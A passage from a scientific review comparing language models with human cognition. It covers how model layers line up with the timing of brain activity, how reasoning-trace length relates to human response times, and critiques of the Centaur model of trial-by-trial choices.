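To isolate the effect of size, Raugel and colleagues compared eight Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same data. The score rose from 0.44 (not statistically significant) at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. More context also raised the score. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.19 with no earlier words in its input and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, although most of the improvement came within the first 50 words. The gains from size also diminished, and a model with 70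 billion parameters scored little higher than the one with 3 billion.

Two bidirectional language models, BERT and RoBERTa, matched the brain's activity about as well overall, but their temporal scores were much lower and not statistically significant. Bidirectional models use the words on both sides of a gap, including words that a listener hasn't heard yet. Untrained models showed no temporal match and predicted very little of the brain's activity. Stacking layers, or even learning a lot about language, therefore doesn't automatically produce the order.

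The pattern appeared in all three listeners, but three people are too few to show how much it varies across the population.

### Order without duration

The temporal score is an ordinary correlation. If layer i has depth lᵢ and peaks at time Tᵢ, and l̄ and T̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(lᵢ − l̄)(Tᵢ − T̄) / √(Σ(lᵢ − l̄)² Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²).

Multiplying every T by ten makes the top and bottom of this fraction ten times larger, so r stays the same. If three equally spaced layers peak at 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, the score is 1. It is also 1 if they peak at one, two and three seconds, or at 100, 101 and 102 milliseconds. A listener who needed three seconds for each word would therefore have the same temporal score as everyone else, despite being too slow to follow a podcast.

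A layer does not correspond to a fixed number of milliseconds. In the temporal pole, Goldstein and colleagues found that layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after, or roughly 11 milliseconds per layer. The same 48 layers covered a shorter period in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, and in the inferior frontal gyrus the layers within some groups peaked at the same delay.

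Brain activity and a model's layers can follow a similar order but change at a different pace. *Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* compared 16 models with scalp recordings of readers' brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Middle-to-late layers best matched the N400, a brain response linked to a word's meaning. The brain activity changed continuously, while the models' vectors often changed in bursts towards the last layers.

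These results can support a process match but not a timing match. How strong that support is depends on how many other procedures would produce the same order. Almost any system that understands speech has to recognise a word before it can relate the word to the rest of the story. If a model's early layers mainly represent the word and its later layers mainly represent the context, they would correspond to early and late brain activity even if the model and the brain did the intermediate work quite differently.

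Some evidence suggests that layers divide the work this way. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, recorded one person's EEG during about 51 hours of reading. They trained a program to identify words by matching half a second of EEG to the vectors from one layer of a Llama model. The program was best at telling apart words from the same passage when it used the first or second layer, and got steadily worse with deeper layers. Deeper layers provided more useful information about which passage the person was reading. The study didn't measure when either kind of information appeared in the brain, but the low temporal score of a model without context fits the same explanation. A shared progression from word to context would still be a real similarity, though a coarse one.

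### Other reasons for a good fit

An encoding model can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with language. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the three datasets used in an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and others. The 2021 paper reported that GPT-2 XL reached the noise ceiling on one dataset, which is the best any model could do given how much the recordings vary between repetitions. It also reported that models better at next-word prediction fitted the brain recordings better, and that even untrained transformers fitted them surprisingly well.

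The main problem was that the 2021 paper had put some sentences from a passage in the training set and others from the same passage in the test set. Brain signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no language and gave similar vectors to items that were close together in time. This baseline did as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but it stayed above the baseline's.

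Even with the data properly divided, simple features explained most of the variation in brain activity that the models could still predict. These features included the position of a word or sentence in its text and the number of words in each stretch of the recording. Together, they accounted for more than 98% of the variation that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. For the trained model, they accounted for more than 80% in every dataset, although the figure for one dataset also included the contribution of static word vectors, which represent a word the same way wherever it appears. Among models that use context, those that predicted the next word better no longer fit brain activity better.

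Hadidi and colleagues stress that their results do not discredit the whole field. Most studies of other datasets had divided their data properly, and studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that are better at prediction also fit brain activity better. The three datasets were also small, which may have disadvantaged large models.

Neither Goldstein and colleagues nor Raugel and colleagues used any of the three datasets. Slow drift and position also explain a high score better than they explain an ordered sequence of peaks, because a feature that every layer shares would tend to raise all the curves together. Untrained models' failure in the MEG study also counts against such a simple explanation. But a high score by itself now means much less. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter criteria and found that none of the tested models'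 representations met them, because controls could account for the apparent matches.

Defenders can point to an experiment that changes the model instead of only measuring it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at next-word prediction. They became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. The paper concludes that a match with the brain is crucial for strong linguistic performance. This suggests that the regression picks up something the model needs. However, recordings of people understanding language contain information about meaning and grammar, so training a model to lose whatever predicts those recordings may make it worse at handling both. That could happen even if the model and the brain used this information in different ways.

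### Activity before the word

The brain may also prepare for a word in advance, which could explain why some early layers peaked before the word began. In 2022, Goldstein and others reported, using the same podcast recordings, that a word's vector could predict brain activity up to two seconds before the word began. The predictions were more accurate for words that were easier to guess. They took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word and activates its representation early, which researchers call pre-activation. If so, people and language models would share their most basic operation, predicting the next word.

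But neighbouring words carry information about each other. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the word "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock". A regression that receives the vector for "Holmes" can therefore learn to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" half a second earlier, even if the listener wasn't predicting the next word.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026), Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested this by replacing the brain signal with things that can't predict anything, including the sound of the speech itself. A word's vector predicted the sound before the word, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. Both supposed signs of prediction therefore appeared in sound recordings, including that of the original podcast. They remained after the usual corrections, such as removing repeated word pairs or subtracting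 whatever the previous word's vector could predict.

Schönmann and colleagues don't deny that the brain predicts, and effects of predictability on reading times are among the evidence that it does. They propose that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if the word's vector predicts that activity better than it predicts the sound, which it didn't in their data. One reviewer noted that the result doesn't settle whether some pre-activation remains once these dependencies are accounted for. They replied that their method can't separate pre-activation from the dependencies.

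Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, looked for pre-activation more directly, in the podcast data and in ten-hour MEG recordings. They reasoned that if the brain activates a word early, a regression fitted to activity 300 milliseconds after the word begins should also work on activity before the word. It worked only in a narrow window just before the word, which could explain at most about 400 milliseconds of the earlier effect. Adding the next word's vector to the regression improved the fit only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, roughly when the listener heard the next one. Adding the previous word's vector helped straight away.

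A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that a prediction needn't look like the response to the word itself. The brain might represent it in a more abstract form and convert it when the word arrives. In their reply, Azizpour and colleagues accepted that the first test rules out only early use of the same neural code, but argued that the second would have detected the upcoming word in any form that a linear regression can read. The brain may still predict words in a form that a linear regression can't read from these recordings, but the recordings are no longer good evidence that it predicts them the way GPT-2 does.

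The same dependencies make the order of the layers harder to interpret. A layer with information about a neighbouring word can fit the brain's response to that word, which would move the layer's peak earlier or later. The artificial layers in the podcast study rule out a simple blend of two words as the explanation for the order, but not every influence of this kind.

### Why size helps here and hurts in reading

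Larger models matched the order of brain activity better, although surprisal from larger models usually predicts reading times worse. Surprisal predicts reading times less accurately when the model has been trained on facts the reader doesn't know, such as Presley's birthplace. The temporal score depends only on when each layer's match with brain activity peaks, so these peaks can come in the right order even if a large model has been trained on far more facts than the listener knows.

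In the Pythia models, the temporal score wasn't significantly related to next-word accuracy as size increased, which suggests that something other than better prediction improved the score. The cause may be a clearer division of work between layers. The smallest Pythia model has only six layers, so it has few distinct steps to put in order, while a larger model has more layers in which to separate recognising a word from relating it to its context. This fits Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that larger models' disadvantage in matching human reading mostly disappeared when layers other than the last were considered. A model's internal steps could therefore become more human-like in their order even as its predictions become less human-like.

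## How long people and reasoning models take over a problem

Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, but a reasoning model can spend longer on a hard question by writing a longer reasoning trace. Researchers have compared the length of these traces with human response times on tasks ranging from simple sums to decisions about hate speech.

### Seven tasks and two correlations

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), which used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, another kind of formal logic, relational reasoning (such as working out from a few comparisons whether one person is taller than another), intuitive judgements about short everyday scenes, and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus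 (ARC). In an ARC puzzle, a person has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

Within each task, the researchers checked whether the problems that took people longest also led to the longest traces. The seven correlations averaged 0.57. A correlation of that size means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in how long people take over different problems, so it is a useful but far from complete guide to, for example, which syllogisms people will solve slowly.

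The comparison across tasks uses one average response time and one average token count for each task. The correlation was 0.97, but it rests on only seven points. If the seven tasks were a random sample of reasoning tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to above 0.99. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both. People and the model would both be expected to spend longer on an ARC puzzle than on a sum. When Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two other models on the six tasks other than ARC, the correlation was about 0.89. With six points, the same calculation gives an interval from about 0.28 to 0.99.

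Human response times also include reading the problem and entering the answer, which for ARC means colouring in a grid. But people seem to think longer about harder puzzles. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the difficulty of an ARC-style puzzle and how long people studied it before making their first edit.

The match is interesting because nobody designed the models to produce it. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, said in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that developers of reasoning models want correct answers and don't care whether the models reach them as humans do.

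### The exchange in PNAS

PNAS, the journal that published the study, later printed three critical letters and the researchers' replies.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if a model's reasoning tokens reflect thinking that the problem requires, the model should do worse when it writes fewer of them. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at several effort settings, including one with no reasoning trace. On five of six tasks, its accuracy hardly changed. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggested that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions. Models might therefore write more about hard problems out of learned habit,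 even when the extra text doesn't help solve them.

De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and varies with the main features that make a problem complex. There is some support for the link to accuracy on harder problems. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models, including gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of difficult exam questions and found that accuracy rose as the models got further through their traces. Reasoning models already get nearly all of the arithmetic problems right, so more tokens can hardly improve their accuracy there. But arithmetic is also part of the evidence that trace length correlates with how long people take. If a model can do a sum just as well without a trace, the length of the trace doesn't measure how much computation the sum requires, even if the correlation holds.

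Yueqing Hu, the first author of the later study of effort settings, argued in the second letter that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model reach an answer without describing the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to track the effort of human thinking. People's response times are also informative, even though their explanations of how they solved a problem can be wrong. This is a good defence of trace length as a measure, but it also means that a trace with human-looking steps in a human-looking order is not, by itself, evidence that the model's process matches a person's.

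In the third letter, Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. His analogy was a bird and a car, which both take longer to travel farther but move in completely different ways. De Varda and colleagues argue that the match in effort is an empirical fact worth explaining, and that two different systems might both adapt their effort to the structure of a problem. They don't claim that people and models use the same algorithm.

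This comes close to Pylyshyn's complexity equivalence, which is not enough to show that two systems use the same procedure. The PNAS study is therefore relevant evidence for a process match, but it covers only how much processing each problem takes relative to the others, not the order of the steps within it.

### Changing the effort and the training

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on a model's effort setting. They ran gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. Within each task, the correlation with human response times stayed nearly the same at all three settings.

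However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces either. On arithmetic, both models wrote about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The correlation between trace length and human times therefore couldn't change much, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the traces became much longer or shorter. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting only limits the maximum length of the trace, and that training determines how a model distributes its tokens between problems. The same weakness probably affects most of the settings that Vankov and colleagues compared, but not the one that removed the trace altogether.

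Hu and Wang obtained more informative results with arithmetic. They compared groups of sums that differed in one respect, such as whether they required carrying or had three numbers instead of two. The models wrote longer traces for the harder group in 47 of 48 comparisons. These included comparisons of one-digit with two-digit sums, for which Vankov and colleagues had seen little difference in a sample of a dozen problems. People were significantly slower on sums that required carrying when the sums were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, but the smaller one did not. A general habit of writing more about anything that looks difficult would be unlikely to produce this specific match, although a model could still have learned the pattern from detailed examples.

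Reasoning models don't always write more for harder problems, even in simple comparisons. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote around 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add numbers and then square the result. It was also less accurate on the two-step task, so its shorter traces there don't mean it found the task easy.

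The best evidence against learned verbosity comes from models trained by imitation. Developers often produce a cheaper reasoning model by training it to imitate the traces of a stronger one. Yueqing Hu and others tested such imitators in an earlier study, which Hu and Wang summarise. The imitators still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the original models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. If the match with human times came from copying long solutions to hard problems, the imitators should have kept it.

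Some of the drop might be because the imitators are less capable. But the result suggests that rewarding correct answers can lead a model to distribute its effort more like people do, even if the same training makes its answers less like theirs.

### Judgements, explanations and invented words

Most reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested whether the match extends to a task with no correct answers. In the experiment, 1,854 people chose which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

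The choice was easy when one post contained a much more offensive slur than the other, but when both contained the same slur, it had to depend on something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31% longer on pairs with the same slur, and the models' traces were between 51% and 306% longer. Summaries of the traces from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mentioned replies and like counts more often for these pairs. Davidson deliberately varied the difficulty by changing the slurs, so this is better evidence that difficulty causes the extra effort than a correlation across existing problems would be.

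The correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual response times, such as the difference between a fast reader and a slow one. The higher figures are a fair measure of how well people and models agree about which kinds of pair are hard, but they don't mean that trace length can predict how long one person will take over one decision. The same limit applies to the correlation of 0.97 across whole tasks.

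Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used short stories with a missing middle. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The 120 participants had to choose the better of two explanations for each story. For this one, it was that Alec's phone had rung during a performance. Unlike syllogisms, these stories have no formal marker of difficulty. Some forms of syllogism are known to be hard, so a model could learn to write more whenever it sees one of them.

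Longer stories took longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing response times with traces. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, accounted for about 35% of the variation that any model could have explained, given the noise in the human times. Single traces are noisy too, and averaging 25 per story from gpt-oss-20b, sampled with the recommended amount of randomness, raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

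Reasoning training and model size made less difference than one might expect. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33. With one trace per story, gpt-oss-20b had the second-highest correlation, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, which has over 30 times as many parameters. Larger models may reproduce some fine details better, as with carrying, but these results give no general reason to expect scale to improve the match.

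The match was mostly absent in a study of invented words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, gave language models two tests that Italian speakers had taken in an earlier study. In the first, the task was to choose which of two made-up words seemed closer in meaning to a real one, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" seemed closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the second, it was to choose which of two real words seemed closer to a made-up one. Of the eight correlations they calculated between human response times and the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, only one was statistically significant, and barely so.

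Each experiment had only 50 items, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and the researchers could have missed a weaker one. The task also differs from the others in that people seem to judge these words largely by feel, using parts of words that hint at a meaning. Writing out reasons may not help a model do the same. The models' choices often agreed with people's no more than expected by chance. Trace length may track human time only on problems that a person could usefully talk through.

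### Giving up and carrying on

Even a perfect correlation can hide opposite behaviour. Suppose that three puzzles take people an average of 10, 20 and 40 seconds, and a model writes an average of 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them. The model writes exactly ten tokens for every human second, so the correlation across the puzzles is 1. Now suppose that half of the attempts at each puzzle succeed, and that successful and failed attempts differ as follows:

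| Puzzle | People, average | People, solved | People, failed | Model, average | Model, solved | Model, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 12 s | 8 s | 100 tokens | 80 | 120 |
| B | 20 s | 24 s | 16 s | 200 tokens | 160 | 240 |
| C | 40 s | 48 s | 32 s | 400 tokens | 320 | 480 |

On every puzzle, people who fail stop sooner than people who succeed, while the model writes more when it fails. The correlation is still perfect because it uses only the averages.

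Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a similar pattern in real data, including the model traces that de Varda and colleagues had released. Wang uses "difficulty registration" to mean sensitivity to how hard a problem is, which shows up as spending longer on harder problems, and "deliberation allocation" to mean how a person or model distributes further work once a problem has proved difficult.

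To separate the two, Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. In simplified form, the analysis fits the equation

log t = αᵢ + δ + βc + γcm.

Here t is the time or number of tokens, αᵢ adjusts for how long problem i usually takes, and δ adjusts for the person or model making the attempt. The variable c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and m is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The difference between success and failure is therefore β for people and β + γ for models.

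The main test used 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. The models' reasoning traces tended to be somewhat longer on puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But when Wang analysed people and models separately, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. In the joint analysis, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (γ = −0.66, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

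People's edits to the grid help explain the human pattern. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits, and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still got the puzzle wrong. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the difference in time between successful and failed attempts, so part of the extra time on solved puzzles may be the time it takes to draw a complete answer.

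The models' failed traces also contained more expressions like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length. The models' pattern of persistence differed from people's, even though these expressions may look like human hesitation.

The results for intuitive reasoning were in the same direction, although the difference for people wasn't statistically significant on its own. The results for relational reasoning were more mixed. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. When Wang analysed them together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failed attempts were longer. The joint analysis estimates how long each problem usually takes mainly from the much larger human sample, and the problems that are slow for people aren't always slow for models. Each model also made only five to eight mistakes on this task. The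 task therefore doesn't clearly show that people and models behave in opposite ways, and the difference between them may depend on the kind of problem.

Even the ARC result has limits. The data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so comparing correct and wrong attempts partly means comparing different models. A model that suits a puzzle may be more likely to solve it and also need fewer tokens. Similarly, patient people may take longer and succeed more often. The six models all date from 2025, and most of them failed most of the puzzles, with QwQ-32B failing 380 of 400. A model that could solve nearly all the puzzles might behave differently. *How AI agents search* reports that correct answers from AI search agents usually came with shorter traces than wrong ones, but the differences were small and there were exceptions.

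How models allocate time, including when they give up, is a harder test of the claim that they reproduce human dynamics than whether they take longer over harder problems. Any system that needs more steps for harder problems will take longer over them. But deciding when to give up depends on how the attempt has gone so far, and the claim is about this kind of dependence on earlier events. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a related split in decisions under uncertainty. Reasoning made the way models' beliefs changed more human-like, but models still differed from people in how they looked for information.

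Wang suggests that the difference in persistence could come from how people and models value further work. On this account, it is worth continuing when

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] > κ,

where sₜ is the state of the attempt after t steps, V is the expected value of stopping there with the best available answer, and κ is the cost of another step. Suppose that solving a puzzle is worth 10 points, and that another minute would raise the chance of success from 30% to 35%. The expected gain is half a point. A person who values a minute of their time at one point should stop, while a model for which the same amount of work costs a tenth of a point should continue. A model might also continue because it overestimates the benefit of another step, or because its training rewarded long responses for their own sake.

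Wang proposes an experiment that could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers would run the same model on the same problem many times, randomly assign each run a token budget, and ask for an answer when the budget ran out, much as psychologists vary the time people have to respond. This would change the length of the traces much more reliably than the effort settings did. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, long failures would be worth accepting in order to solve more problems overall. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the models would be reasoning past the point where it helps.

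## Trial-by-trial choices and the Centaur model

Experiments in which people make many choices in a row and see the result of each one let researchers study more closely how behaviour depends on earlier events. In a bandit task, for example, a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("bandits") without knowing how well each one pays. Centaur is the best-known attempt to capture such behaviour with a language model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as able to predict and simulate what people do in any experiment that researchers can describe in words.

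### Turning experiments into text

Centaur began as Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on Psych-101, a smaller, specialised dataset they built from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's whole session as one text, starting with the instructions and continuing trial by trial. A typical line from a bandit task is "You press L and get 84 points", with brackets around the L to mark it as the person's choice.

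The training minimised the average surprisal of these choices:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(cₜ | everything in the session before cₜ),

where cₜ is the choice on trial t and N is the number of choices. The loss ignored how well the model predicted the instructions or the payoffs. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained only small additional matrices, called low-rank adapters, which added 0.15% to the number of parameters. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

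Centaur therefore tests whether a large transformer can learn human dynamics from records of human choices, not whether those dynamics emerge from predicting ordinary text.

### Predicting the next choice

Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and measured fit with the same formula, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns equal probability to two options scores 0.69, and lower scores are better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, such as prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles.

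| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Among the experiments that had a specialised model, Centaur did better in all but one. But Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each person separately. Centaur, by contrast, can learn a person's habits from earlier in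 the session.

The other rows show results for Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. In the two-step task, a person chooses a spaceship that usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then makes a second choice there in search of treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The three-option bandit task was a modest change, since Psych-101 contained bandit tasks with two options and with more than three. The specialised model did badly on it partly because its parameters came from a two-option task. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, since Binz and colleagues had deliberately left it out of the training data. Centaur also scored better than Llama on all six further experiments they tried, which included moral dilemmas and economic games, although on one of them the difference wasn't statistically significant.

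These results are good evidence that the model's output matches people's choices, and they include some dynamics because each prediction depends on what the person did before.

### Response times and brain activity

Centaur's output contains no times, so Binz and colleagues used a linking hypothesis called Hick's law, which relates response time to uncertainty about the response. They measured uncertainty as entropy:

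H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the available options. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 90% and 10% give about 0.47 bits, so the second choice should be faster. In nearly four million response times, a regression using Centaur's entropy accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'.

The 87% is a conditional R², so it also includes variation that the regression attributes to differences between groups in the data, such as some participants being slower than others. The comparison between the models is more informative than this figure. It suggests that people slow down where Centaur's predictions are less certain, which could support a process match but not a timing match.

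Binz and colleagues also used the internal vectors of Centaur and Llama to predict fMRI scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's vectors predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared. The predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one people used to press the buttons. Centaur may fit the scans better partly because it predicts the button press better. In a second set of scans, from five people reading short sentences, the improvement over Llama was barely significant overall and not significant at any single layer. Neither analysis tested whether successive layers match successive moments of brain activity.

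### Letting the model continue by itself

All the scores in the table measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their real history, not how well it does in free-running simulation, where the model continues from its own choices and their results.

The two can give very different results. Suppose a person switches between two machines once in every ten trials, always because the other machine has started to pay better. A rule that repeats the person's last choice is right on 90% of trials, but when run by itself, it never switches. Adding a 10% chance of switching at random would give the rule a score of 0.33, far better than guessing, and make it switch about as often as the person. But its switches would be unrelated to the payoffs that cause the person to switch. One-step prediction hides this fault because the rule always starts from the person's real last choice, even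 after a mistake.

Binz and colleagues call free-running simulation a much stronger test and ran it on three tasks. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two machines after some practice trials, with either one choice left or several. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, with a similar spread. Centaur was also about as likely as people to choose the less familiar machine to gain information. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever paid off, while others consider which spaceship usually flies where. Centaur's simulated participants showed the same mixture of strategies.

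In the third task, participants predicted the moves of either another person or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial player's, much like the original participants.

Namazova and colleagues found larger differences when they followed the choices from trial to trial. In their first task, one machine paid out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and after 50 trials the two swapped. The comparison here was not with people but with a simulated learner, which updates the value V of the machine it has just chosen:

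V ← V + α(r − V).

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward, and the learning rate, α, was 0.5. Suppose the two machines have values of 0.8 and 0.2. With the settings in the study, the learner picks the first machine 82% of the time. If that machine gives no reward, its value falls to 0.4 and the learner picks it 62% of the time. If it gives no reward again, its value falls to 0.2 and the learner picks each machine half the time. The learner changes its behaviour within a few trials, as people generally do.

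Centaur predicted the learner's next choice better than Llama did. But when the models made their own choices, Centaur adapted less to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth as if the payoffs made no difference. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions behaved more like the learner, even though it predicted the learner's choices less accurately.

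The second task, the horizon task, was part of Centaur's training data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and they choose the better machine more often as the six choices go on. Centaur's own choices showed neither pattern clearly, although it predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model. This result seems to conflict with the earlier simulation because the two studies measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and a summary measure of exploration. A simulated participant can earn a normal total without improving over the trials as people do, so the course of the choices is better evidence about dynamics than the total.

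The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, wasn't in Centaur's training data. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. In free-running simulation, Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule after negative feedback and by abandoning a correct one. It also predicted human choices less well than a specialised model, but that model had an advantage because Namazova and colleagues had fitted it to other people doing the same test. The simulation errors are stronger evidence against Centaur.

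The three tasks show that a good one-step score doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour, even on a task from the training data, but they can't show how Centaur would behave in the other experiments. Small errors can also add up in a free-running simulation, as they do in generated text, but a run that never responds to the swap lacks the main behaviour the task measures.

### Inhuman memory and speed

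Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues changed the experiments to see whether Centaur has human limits. In a digit-span task, a person repeats a list of digits they have heard or read, and most people can manage about seven. Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur showed no such limit and sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. In a reaction-time task, it could respond accurately in 1 millisecond when asked to, which is too fast for any person.

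A transformer's nearly perfect memory for its input explains the memory result. Fine-tuning on data from people recalling lists of ordinary length taught Centaur how people respond to those lists, but it didn't limit the model's memory.

The 1-millisecond result is weaker evidence about Centaur's speed, because stating a time in the prompt doesn't change how long the computer takes. It does show that an instruction to hurry need not make Centaur less accurate, whereas people who hurry make more mistakes, a trade-off that is one of the best-known features of human timing.

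In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that Binz and colleagues never put Centaur through severe tests of this kind. A model with the right process would fail at 256 digits because its memory was limited, and would need no examples of people failing. This weakens a reply that defenders could make, that no model should have to predict behaviour far outside its data.

### How much the task itself matters

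Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested how much Centaur's predictions depend on the description of the task and how much on the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models on some tasks without task information, but did worse than them on others without earlier choices. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

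A test in the original Centaur study also suggests this. On two experiments, Binz and colleagues made Centaur predict each response without seeing the earlier trials. It then did only about as well as the specialised models, rather than better. People's choices do depend on earlier trials, so using them isn't a fault in itself. But a model could learn that people often repeat their choices without learning what makes them stop.

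In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had performed best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. But its predictions were significantly worse with every altered version than with the original text. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

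The misleading instruction to press J every time is a weaker test than it looks. In one task, people decided whether to plant trees with different amounts of leaves and branches. After a few trials, the text includes both accepted and rejected trees, so the participant is plainly not following that instruction, and a good predictor should rely on the participant's earlier choices instead. Removing the instructions is also a weaker test than it looks, because the remaining text still describes each tree and the points it earned. Both tests show that Centaur doesn't follow instructions as a participant would, but they don't show that it ignores the task.

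Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed the information in smaller steps. They fine-tuned their own models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. For each altered text, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − altered score) / (ln k − original score),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing evenly. Suppose that there are two options and that removing the instructions worsens a model's score from 0.45 to 0.49. R is then about 0.84, so the model has kept 84% of its advantage. The average results were:

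| What the model received | R |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and results replaced by phrases like "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
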